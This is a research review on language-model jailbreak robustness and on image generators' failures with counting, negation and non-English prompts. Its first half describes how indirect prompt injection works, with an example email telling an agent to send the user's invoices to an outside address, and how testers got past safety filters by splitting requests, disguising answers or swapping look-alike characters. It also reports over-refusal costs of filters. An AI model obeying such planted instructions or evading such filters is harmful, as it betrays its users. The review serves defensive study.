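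The chance of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, which gives 0.63. If training lowers the first to 0.01 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.009, and the model passes an ordinary test. But if an attacker gets it past the opening, the chance of a harmful continuation is still 0.9. Deeper training would lower that second number too. (The numbers are invented, but Qi and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities before and after safety training differed much more at the first tokens than at later ones.)

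This would explain why several apparently unrelated attacks work, including those that influence how the answer begins and those that sample many replies. It also fits how easily further training can undo safety training. Six training updates on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason why safety training concentrates on early tokens. Ordinary training on example answers raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If a harmful request makes the first word of a refusal unlikely, with *p* = 0.02, then 1 − *p* is 0.98 and training raises the score strongly. Once the refusal has begun, the model can predict how it continues. If *p* is then 0.95,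 1 − *p* is only 0.05, so training changes little there.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, which they reasonably call high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But at that probability, training still pushes on later tokens half as hard as it could, so the effect is probably weaker than the theorem suggests. Another reason, according to Qi and colleagues, is that people writing training examples hardly ever begin a harmful answer and then refuse.

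*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and doesn't show that later training changes only style. The most direct evidence requires comparing a model with its version from before safety training, which outsiders can't do for closed models.

### Instructions hidden in documents

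When an agent reads web pages, emails or files, someone other than the user can attack it by placing instructions in that material, a method called indirect prompt injection. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that such attacks can exploit a model without the user knowing or taking part.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the user's invoices to an outside address. The developer's rules, the user's request and the email all reach the network as tokens in one sequence. The model has to distinguish which instructions to follow, although instruction tuning has trained it to follow instructions in general.

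Training a model to refuse dangerous subjects gives limited protection against malicious instructions to do ordinary tasks. Forwarding an invoice, for example, is normal when the user asks for it but can be harmful when an attacker does. A filter for weapons information would not block it either. If the attack succeeds, an agent that can only read does less damage than one that can also send messages or make payments.

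### Repeated attempts

The writer of a hidden instruction can put it in thousands of documents, and an ordinary attacker can send thousands of prompts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the formula from the first section gives the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1 percent and *n* at 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. When *p* is small, this chance depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, so a defence that makes success ten times rarer forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That would stop most people who type prompts by hand, but it would not stop a program unless the provider notices the attempts and closes the account.

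The formula is accurate only if every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before, but real requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose the average chance over many requests is again 0.1 percent, but one request in a hundred has a 10 percent chance and the rest have none. A thousand attempts at each request would then get harmful answers to only 1 percent of the requests, rather than the 63 percent given by the formula. Whenever the chance varies between requests, using the average in the formula overstates how many will eventually succeed.

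Franco's data show this kind of departure. One attack used up to three rounds, with another model rewriting the prompt after each refusal. The first round produced 52 percent of the successes against Claude Fable 5 and 54 percent against Fable 5.1. If the chance of success had stayed the same, each round would have produced about a third. Although the attacking model could learn from earlier refusals, the later rounds added less, probably because the easiest requests had already succeeded.

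Switching methods can help more than persisting with one. In the 2023 tests, the best single attack on Claude v1.3 worked on 84 percent of the prompts, but at least one attack in the set worked on every prompt. In Qi and colleagues' tests, sampling replies at different randomness settings also raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 54.9 percent. So a low *p* for one method doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve overall.

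Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4 percent under attack. These figures come from *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

### Larger models

Howe and colleagues tested whether size alone makes models harder to attack, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as recognising spam, because even small models can do them and success is unambiguous. The attacks added a string of tokens, found by a search program, that made the model change a correct answer.

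Without safety training, the results varied by task. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. By contrast, among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already been through safety training, larger models were consistently more robust in a test of harmful requests. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example. Size may help mainly by making safety training work better.

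The type of attack matters too. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. One attack used the model's internal gradients to search for a string, and the other drew on a fixed set of prompt templates. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded within ten steps, and the average computation needed to reach 50 percent, in trillions of operations:

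| Parameters | Gradient search, success | Gradient search, computation | Templates, success | Templates, computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99 | 20.0 | 99 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81 | 173.7 | 98 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73 | 399.7 | 94 | 22.8 |

Most of the twentyfold increase in the compute needed for gradient search would have occurred even if the attacker had needed no extra steps, because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest and each run takes about 14 times as much compute. The falling success rate is better evidence that size helped. However, size made little difference against templates, and an attacker can choose the method that takes less compute.

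In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that size doesn't predict robustness. Larger models tended to be safer (the correlation between size and attack success was −0.64), but with only seven models the correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), so it neither establishes a benefit from size nor rules one out. Differences between developers may have mattered more, since Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the prompts, Mistral-7B to 62.0 percent and Phi-4-14B to 20.0 percent.

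These rates are provisional. The judge model was Phi-4-14B, itself one of the seven models, and the researchers have not yet validated its labels against human ones. It counted partly harmful answers as successes, and rated only 2.6 percent of all answers fully harmful. An earlier, rule-based judge had given Llama-3.1-8B a much higher rate than Llama-3-8B, 40.8 against 16.8 percent, partly because it didn't recognise refusals containing curly apostrophes. With Phi-4-14B as the judge, the rates were 18.4 and 17.2 percent.

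### Newer models

Nor is a newer model necessarily safer. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran two kinds of attack against three Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. In adaptive search, an attacking model explores many versions of a prompt and uses the target's replies to choose between them. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once to make it sound legitimate. A success had to convince at least four of five judge models from different companies. The table gives the results in percent, with Fable 5.1 the newest of the three:

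| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Adaptive search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Adaptive search, only prompts that got a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, only prompts that got a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Fable 5 replied to 56 percent of the prompts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8 and 76 percent for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got a reply, adaptive search worked about equally well on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so much of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from not replying. The differences under persuasion remained large among prompts that got a reply, so replying more often than Fable 5 doesn't explain Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion.

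The averages also hide that a single release can improve on some subjects and get worse on others. Under adaptive search, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful answers on child safety than Fable 5, down from 10.2 to 5.5 percent, but did worse on most other subjects. Opus 4.8 did much worse than either Fable model on cybersecurity. An organisation choosing a model would need the results for its own kind of use.

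A newer attacking model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1 and may have been more persuasive, which weakens the comparison. A more persuasive attacker can't easily explain the improvement on child safety, but Franco treats the exact size of the difference as uncertain. The ranking also depends on how many judges' votes are required. Opus 4.8 would have come last if one or two votes had been enough, though Fable 5 came out best under every rule. Franco did not model all the filters that protect finished products, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary Claude user would get harmful answers.

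### Training on attacks

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds cut the attack success rate on several classification tasks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall.

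The attacker can also spend more. For a model of fixed size, Howe and colleagues describe the computation *A* needed to keep a 2 percent success rate as roughly a power of the defender's training computation *D*:

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*, with *s* below 1.

If *s* were 0.5, doubling *D* would multiply *A* by only 1.41, so an attacker who also doubled spending would come out ahead. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested. But larger models required more from the attacker to begin with, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, though this is a long extrapolation from small models and simple classification tasks.

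Training also protects best against attacks that resemble the training examples. When Howe and colleagues moved the added string a short way within the prompt, larger models kept most of their protection, but no model reliably did so when they moved it further.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the concentration on first words directly. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its normal behaviour. The table gives attack success in percent on their main test set:

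| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the opening of the answer | 42.1 to 57.0 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Optimised strings | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The repair reduced general usefulness only slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. This comparison does not measure over-refusal. The optimised strings still succeeded half as often as before the repair, which suggests that shallow training only partly explains why they work.

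Newer methods have the same aim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged training suppressed unsafe text nearly three times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens. In *ShallowDefend*, the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and safety training influences the whole assessment. After the decision, models with and without that training behave increasingly alike, so protection depends heavily on a correct assessment.

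Later training for other purposes can weaken these gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Template attacks succeeded on 50 percent of requests after instruction tuning, 67 percent after preference alignment and 90 percent after training with rewards for checkable answers. Developers who test safety only after instruction tuning would miss that increase.

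### More time to reason

A model that reasons before answering might notice that a request is harmful or that someone is trying to manipulate it. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that more computation while reasoning can reliably improve robustness. In contrast, *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that when researchers induced longer reasoning in standard models, safety declined under every attack they tested.

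The two results don't directly contradict each other. The 2026 study used its own technique to simulate deep reasoning in models that normally answer directly, which may differ from training a model to reason. Wei and colleagues' account makes both outcomes plausible, since extra reasoning could help a model recognise a disguised request or carry it out. Longer reasoning also uses more tokens, so users pay more even for harmless requests.

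### Filters and their costs

A filter can stop a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse. To build Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had language models generate training examples from it. They then added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The system has two filters. The one that checks the answer estimates after each new token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and can stop it midway.

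A Claude model with both filters refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14 percent without them. The filters increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or nearly 4 more refusals per 1,000 conversations if each conversation counts once, and raised the computation needed for answers by 23.7 percent. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers, but it refused far more requests, so that result is weaker evidence about a version people would want to use.

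Automated attempts held back from training are easier to stop than people who study the defence. In further tests, Anthropic found ways past the first system that split up a request or disguised the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore compares systems by how often testers found a serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

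| System | Queries by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads the answer with its conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| A light filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The vulnerability counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could easily be luck. Finding five in 569,000 is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement, since testers would have found between ten and eleven at the first system's rate. But expert testers outside the bounty programme still broke the two-step system, using substantial effort and automated tools. If the independence formula applied, a rate of 8.8 per million would give a 58 percent chance of at least one serious vulnerability in 100,000 queries written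 with similar skill.

Anthropic then replaced the light filter with a small detector that reads the main model's activations, and also used such a detector in the second step. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' objection that a filter must be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a weaker filter can't interpret everything the model can. The detector can use the main model's own interpretation of a disguised request.

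The resulting system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single filter in the table. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model. Over-refusal is therefore a much smaller problem than in 2025, at least for the narrow set of subjects these filters cover, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fraud and harassment are harder to filter because harmful and harmless requests on those subjects can look alike.

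Getting past a filter may also make the answer worse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam using two attacks that disguise text, and its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

### Attackers who study the defence

Many defences look strong because their developers tested them only on existing attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for 12 published defences. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Anthropic's tests are more demanding because people could adapt to the filters, but the company was testing its own product.

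FAR.AI provides an outside comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its program combined known jailbreak techniques into many attacks and estimated the cost of finding one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack that worked across every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

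This is consistent with Franco getting harmful answers from Fable 5, because a method can work on a few requests without working on three quarters of them. FAR.AI's figures also assume an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert help produced about ten times as many successful attacks.

Developers of closed models can respond to attacks by updating their filters or blocking accounts. Anyone who has an open model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded, so an attack that works on them will keep working.

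## Image generators: counting, negation, unusual scenes and other languages

Image generators can produce convincing pictures that don't match the prompt. The leading generators now draw most of what an ordinary English prompt asks for, but they still make mistakes with exact numbers, things the prompt excludes, and scenes that contradict the usual patterns in their training data. Many open models also lose much of a prompt's meaning when it isn't in English. In some, the language itself affects what they draw, so a prompt in Finnish may produce snowy forests just because it is in Finnish.

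### How "three red cubes and no sphere" becomes a picture

Once the tokenizer has cut this prompt into tokens, a diffusion model turns it into a picture in three steps:

1. In the text encoder, attention should connect "three" and "red" with "cubes", and "no" with "sphere".
2. The image network starts from random noise, estimates which part of the current image is noise, and removes some of it. Each region of the image uses attention to take in information from the prompt, so a region that is becoming a cube should use "red" and "cubes".
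3. The network repeats the second step, typically between 4 and 50 times, until the picture is clear.

The encoder can lose the prompt's structure. CLIP, the encoder in many older generators, learned by matching whole pictures with whole captions. The objects and colours alone were usually enough to find the match, so training did little to make CLIP record which colour belonged to which object. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *WeGenBench* that a widely used score based on CLIP stays high even when a picture swaps the colours of its two subjects. Negation is harder still. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so a caption with the word "sphere" nearly always came with a picture of one. CLIP models do little better than chance on captions that contain a negation, according to Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) in *NegT2IBench*.

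The image network can also introduce errors. If regions outside the cubes respond to "red", the table turns red too. The network doesn't explicitly count the cubes. It makes each region look more like part of a plausible picture, and a fourth cube looks as plausible as the third. The rough layout forms in the early steps, so later steps tend to sharpen an extra cube instead of removing it.

Many diffusion models then exaggerate the prompt's influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt. The software combines the two estimates:

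*ε* = *ε*_blank + *w* × (*ε*_prompt − *ε*_blank), with *w* above 1.

If the words "no sphere" make a sphere even slightly more likely than the blank prompt does, guidance increases the difference. Some programs offer a separate field for a "negative prompt", which replaces the blank prompt in this formula. Typing "sphere" there pushes the picture away from spheres. This can work well if the user knows about the field, but it doesn't improve how the model handles "no" in the main prompt.

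### Colours and counts

GenEval, a test from 2023, shows how much generators have improved at simple combinations. It has 553 prompts in six categories, and *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) gives "a red cube and a blue sphere" as an example of the hardest. An object-detection program checks the pictures. Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compare their own generator, NeoBabel, with earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures:

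| Model | One object | Counting | Two objects, each with its own colour | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97 | 35 | 6 | 43 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 98 | 39 | 23 | 55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98 | 63 | 36 | 62 |
| Show-o | 98 | 66 | 50 | 68 |
| NeoBabel | 100 | 62 | 77 | 83 |

Generators became far better at assigning colours to the right objects, but counting stopped improving at a little over 60 percent in the last three models. GenEval is now so easy that it no longer separates the best systems. *VisionDirector* (2025) reports a score of 94 percent, and *EPIC* (2026) describes the test as substantially saturated. The detector that scores the pictures has also become less reliable as pictures have changed. When *EPIC* used GPT-5.5 to review pictures that the detector had failed, some matched their prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) says researchers introduced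 a harder test, GenEval2, for both reasons.

WeGenBench, from June 2026, uses longer and more varied prompts. Its general part has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts, and Liang and colleagues score each picture in two ways. In the first, a judge model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are exactly seven pebbles. In the second, another judge, which the team trained on expert reviews, deducts points for errors and gives a mark out of 10. The table shows both scores for all the general prompts and for those that test whether attributes such as colour and material attach to the right objects. The first three models are proprietary and the others are open:

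| Model | Checklist, all | Mark, all | Checklist, attributes | Mark, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.97 | 8.95 | 0.97 | 8.75 |
| Nano-banana-2 | 0.97 | 8.71 | 0.97 | 8.54 |
| Seedream-4.5 | 0.96 | 8.74 | 0.95 | 8.49 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0, with reasoning | 0.95 | 8.32 | 0.95 | 8.09 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.93 | 7.91 | 0.93 | 7.68 |
| GLM-Image | 0.86 | 6.23 | 0.87 | 5.94 |

The average prompt has about nine checklist questions. If errors were independent, a checklist score of 0.97 would mean that only 0.97⁹, or 76 percent, of the pictures passed every question. For GLM-Image the figure would be 26 percent. Errors probably cluster in difficult prompts, so more pictures than this would be fully correct.

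Liang and colleagues describe negation and counting as the weakest abilities across all models, including the best, but they don't publish separate scores for either. One of their example prompts is for five Mexican musicians, with instruments that include a gold trumpet and a white guitar. Even GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-4.5 gave musicians the wrong instruments or left some instruments out. Another prompt is for a concrete sneaker beside one made of neon-orange yarn, and GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo mixed the colours or materials.

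The judges are better at ranking models than at assessing single pictures. Their marks out of 10 put the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.91). But when people and a judge each picked the better of two pictures, they agreed only 71 percent of the time. Most of the team works at Tencent, which also makes HunyuanImage, the highest-scoring open model. OpenAI has updated its generator since the test, and *GenOlympiad* (2026) lists GPT-Image-2.5.

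### Familiar scenes and unusual ones

Text models sometimes produce a common sentence instead of the correct one, and image generators have a similar bias. If nearly every tennis ball in the training pictures was yellow-green, the generator strongly tends to draw them that colour, and the word "white" in a prompt has to overcome that tendency. When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-Image-2 for a white tennis ball, it drew a yellow-green one. This example is weak evidence, though, because the prompt also asked for visible yellow felt fibres.

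Cultural subjects provide better evidence. When the prompt asked for samurai armour in the style of a Japanese woodblock print, weaker models drew armour like a European knight's or failed to reproduce the print style. Across all the cultural prompts, GPT-Image-2 and Nano-banana-2 scored 0.94 on the checklist, while the open models FLUX.2-dev and GLM-Image scored 0.84 and 0.79. All four scored lower than on the attribute prompts, and the open models' scores dropped more. The cause may be a lack of suitable training pictures, but cultural prompts may also be harder in other ways.

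Every model also did much better on short prompts, often by 1.0 to 1.7 marks, and worse on prompts with several subjects or complex actions. Rare scenes usually need longer descriptions than common ones, so unusual requests tend to be difficult because of their length as well as their rarity.

### Why "no sphere" can produce a sphere

An image generator can pass a test of negation without following the negation. A request for "a cup that is not flying" will usually succeed even if the model ignores "not flying", and a model can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore wrote 4,800 prompts that forbid only things the picture might plausibly show, and they fail a picture if any named object is missing. The positive and negated versions of a prompt, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", name the same number of objects, so negated prompts aren't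 harder merely because they name more objects.

Nine of the 11 open model configurations tested did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement, by up to 43.8 percentage points. Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0 to 31.3 percent. Accuracy on whether objects were near or far apart was low with positive statements and hardly changed with negated ones (45.8 and 43.2 percent). When a prompt contained two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4 percent of its pictures right.

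The models avoided a forbidden colour less often than random choice would. The test uses ten colours, so a model that ignored "non-red" and picked one at random would avoid red nine times in ten. The models' accuracy was 31.3 percent, which means that mentioning red made them much more likely to use it. In 41.5 percent of failed statements across the whole test, the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

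Correcting the encoder alone barely helped. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, and accuracy rose from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a weak generator that fails for many other reasons, so the small gain doesn't show that encoders are unimportant, but it fits the first section's argument that the image network does most of the interpreting.

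FLUX.2-dev did best with one positive statement, but Janus-Pro-7B, a multimodal generator, did best when the statement was negated. This doesn't prove that Janus-Pro understands "not" better, since a model that often ignores colour words would also draw fewer forbidden colours.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, included proprietary models as well. They generate one picture from a positive prompt and one from its negated partner, such as "a desk without a lamp". Three detection models then estimate how clearly the lamp appears in each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers take the middle value. The score is

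sensitivity = presence with the positive prompt − presence with the negated prompt.

If the lamp scores 0.64 in the first picture and 0.61 in the second, the sensitivity is 0.03. The three open models (FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5) had sensitivities of at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had sensitivities of about 0.09. On identical prompts, the two proprietary models' sensitivities were 3.3 to 3.5 times as high as those of the open models. Both proprietary models have newer successors.

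The best models may obey more than 9 percent of negations, despite these scores. Even with positive prompts, the average presence was only about 0.64, so a model that removed every forbidden object would score about 0.64 at most. The researchers also couldn't classify many of the pictures because the detectors' confidence was too low.

Among the pictures that could be classified, 8 to 19 percent of pairs clearly showed the object both when the prompt asked for it and when the prompt ruled it out. In another 9 to 25 percent, the models only partly suppressed it. They give "lamp" much more weight than "without", but they don't treat "without a lamp" as a request to add one, since they almost never drew an object only when told not to. Every prompt mentions the object, so the method can't show whether mentioning a lamp makes one more likely than leaving the word out, but the colour results suggest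 that it does.

Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight models that judge pictures and found that all of them agreed with people less when asked "is the bench non-wooden?" than when asked "is the bench wooden?" A judge that shares the generator's weakness with negation could miss the errors it is supposed to find. Both teams therefore check whether each forbidden feature is present.

### Rewriting the prompt and checking the picture

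A language model can remove a negation before the image network receives it. It might rewrite the example as "three red cubes in a row on an otherwise empty white table", which never mentions a sphere and also gives each cube a place. Liang and colleagues tested several open models with and without a stage that reasons about the prompt or rewrites it. The table shows the mark out of 10 and, for separate prompts that ask for written words in the picture, an accuracy score for the individual characters:

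| Model | Mark, without | Mark, with | Characters, without | Characters, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8.26 | 8.32 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 7.72 | 7.81 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ernie-Image-Turbo | 7.87 | 7.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The gains were small, and rewriting made Ernie slightly worse. It also led models to add unrequested words, which lowered the character scores. The benefit was much larger when the prompt required knowledge. On prompts about cultural elements, HunyuanImage's checklist score rose from 0.86 to 0.94 with reasoning. A language model may be able to describe samurai armour to an image network that doesn't recognise the name.

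Other systems check the picture after drawing it. *VisionDirector* adds a planning agent to the Qwen-Image generator. The system produces four pictures, compares them with the prompt, and requests corrections for up to six rounds. *EPIC* reached its 90.0 percent on GenEval with an average of 1.65 runs of the image model and 2.06 calls to a language model per prompt. A checker that can count can catch an unwanted fourth cube, but checking makes each picture slower and more expensive to produce.

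On GenEval, the multimodal generators Janus-Pro and the 8-billion-parameter BLIP3-o scored 80 and 83 percent, compared with 62 for Stable Diffusion 3. But on WeGenBench, the multimodal SenseNova-U1 scored lower than the diffusion model FLUX.2-dev, even with reasoning, so a multimodal design isn't enough by itself to ensure a higher score. Better training data and larger models probably explain part of the improvement on GenEval.

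### When the prompt's language changes the picture

When a user asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person, some generators produce something more like their usual response to Finnish. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) call this "surface over semantics" in *SoS*, because the form of the prompt outweighs its meaning. They combined 171 cultural identities with "person", "woman" and "man" in three sentence patterns, and native speakers translated the prompts from English into 13 other languages. Seven generators produced a picture for each prompt.

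To score a picture, the researchers convert it into a list of numbers, *e*, with a CLIP image encoder. They compare *e* with two averages. One, *m*, is the average for all pictures of the identity in the prompt, whatever the language. The other, *l*, is the average for all pictures from prompts in that language, whatever the identity. The score is

SoS = cos(*m*, *e*) − cos(*l*, *e*),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is at most 1. Suppose the picture for the Finnish prompt has a similarity of 0.70 to the average picture of a German person and 0.75 to the average picture from a Finnish prompt. The score is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, so the language has had more influence than the meaning. A positive score would mean the opposite.

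Six of the seven models had a negative average. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, at −0.048, while Kandinsky 3 was almost neutral at −0.007. Only AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, had a positive average, at 0.05. But even it followed the language more in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers hadn't included in its training.

Holtermann and colleagues report that all the models except AltDiffusion showed a "strong" tendency towards the surface in at least two languages. They gave that label to the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would count as strong even if every model improved.

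Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and with one Stable Diffusion model more than 68 percent of the pictures contained trees. Even with AltDiffusion, more than 16 percent of the pictures from Hindi prompts included a sari, although the prompts covered 171 identities. About a quarter of the pictures Kandinsky 2.1 produced from Chinese prompts showed blood, though nothing in the prompts called for it.

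To find where the tendency arises, the researchers fed activations from earlier encoder layers to the image network in two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. Scores from early layers were mostly just below zero, and those from later layers were more negative. In Kandinsky 3, scores for European languages moved back towards zero from the 20th layer on, while those for most Asian languages became more negative. This fits an encoder that recovers the meaning of text in languages it knows and otherwise relies on how the text looks. But images from early layers often resemble abstract noise, so a score near zero there may only mean that they show neither a German person nor anything Finnish.

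Human labels generally support the score. Three people from Germany, India and China examined 450 pictures, and the score matched their majority choice 74.0 percent of the time, though it was less reliable for English prompts. A negative score isn't always a fault, since a Finnish request for "the president's house" might reasonably mean the Finnish president's. The seven models are several years old, with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 the most recent, so these scores can't show how GPT-Image-2 would behave.

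### Look-alike letters and grammatical gender

Holtermann and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Struppek and colleagues replaced one character in a prompt with a look-alike from another script. This swap could add cultural features associated with that script to the picture. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same to a reader but become different tokens. In the encoder's training data, the Cyrillic letter appears mostly in Russian and related languages, and the encoder passes on that association. Someone could use this to alter other people's pictures without visibly changing the prompt, for instance by sharing a prompt that contains the swapped character for them to copy.

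Grammatical gender can also affect the picture. The French word "sentinelle" (guard) is feminine whether the guard is a man or a woman. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, collected 200 such words from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with the usual stereotype. They gave these words and their English and Chinese translations to DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro.

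Masculine words produced men in 73 percent of the pictures that showed a clear gender, compared with 22 percent for the same concepts in English. The effect appeared for every language and model. Feminine words had a much weaker effect. The paper's summary gives 38 percent women for these words, compared with 28 percent in English. However, the English figures in its results table average about 35 percent, and its text reports an average gain of 3 points. With DALL-E 3, feminine German words lowered the share of women from 53 to 25 percent. DALL-E 3 has a language model rewrite prompts before drawing, which may explain the difference.

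Grammar may not explain all of the difference. One of the masculine French words is "commérage", which means gossip as an activity, while the English word "gossip" can also mean a person who gossips. An English prompt for a portrait of "a gossip" may therefore suggest a stereotype that the French one doesn't. But the masculine effect also appeared when the researchers looked only at occupations, so mismatched translations probably don't explain all of it. The results date from April 2025 and may not hold for newer versions.

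### How much other languages lose, and how training can help

Liang and colleagues found that every model scored lower on Chinese prompts than on English ones, by 0.4 to 5.0 points. Their Chinese prompts aren't translations of the English ones and contain more complex interactions and detailed styles, so the gap may come from harder requests rather than the language. The gap also depends on how well the judge model reads each language.

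Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PAMUK-BENCH*, make a fairer comparison with 10,200 prompts in English, Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. People translated or corrected about four fifths of the translations. The rest came from machine translation, where several versions agreed. The researchers then trained each generator further on some of the translated prompts. The table gives CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt:

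| Model | English | Other languages | Other languages, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 27.06 | 16.83 | 22.39 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 26.25 | 15.60 | 23.77 |

The extra training closed 54 percent of the gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 77 percent for PixArt-Sigma. It helped most in Arabic and Hindi, where most of the models had been weakest. Since an existing generator can learn so much from a few thousand prompts, much of the problem must come from a lack of training in these languages. However, the study tested older open models, not the leading proprietary ones.

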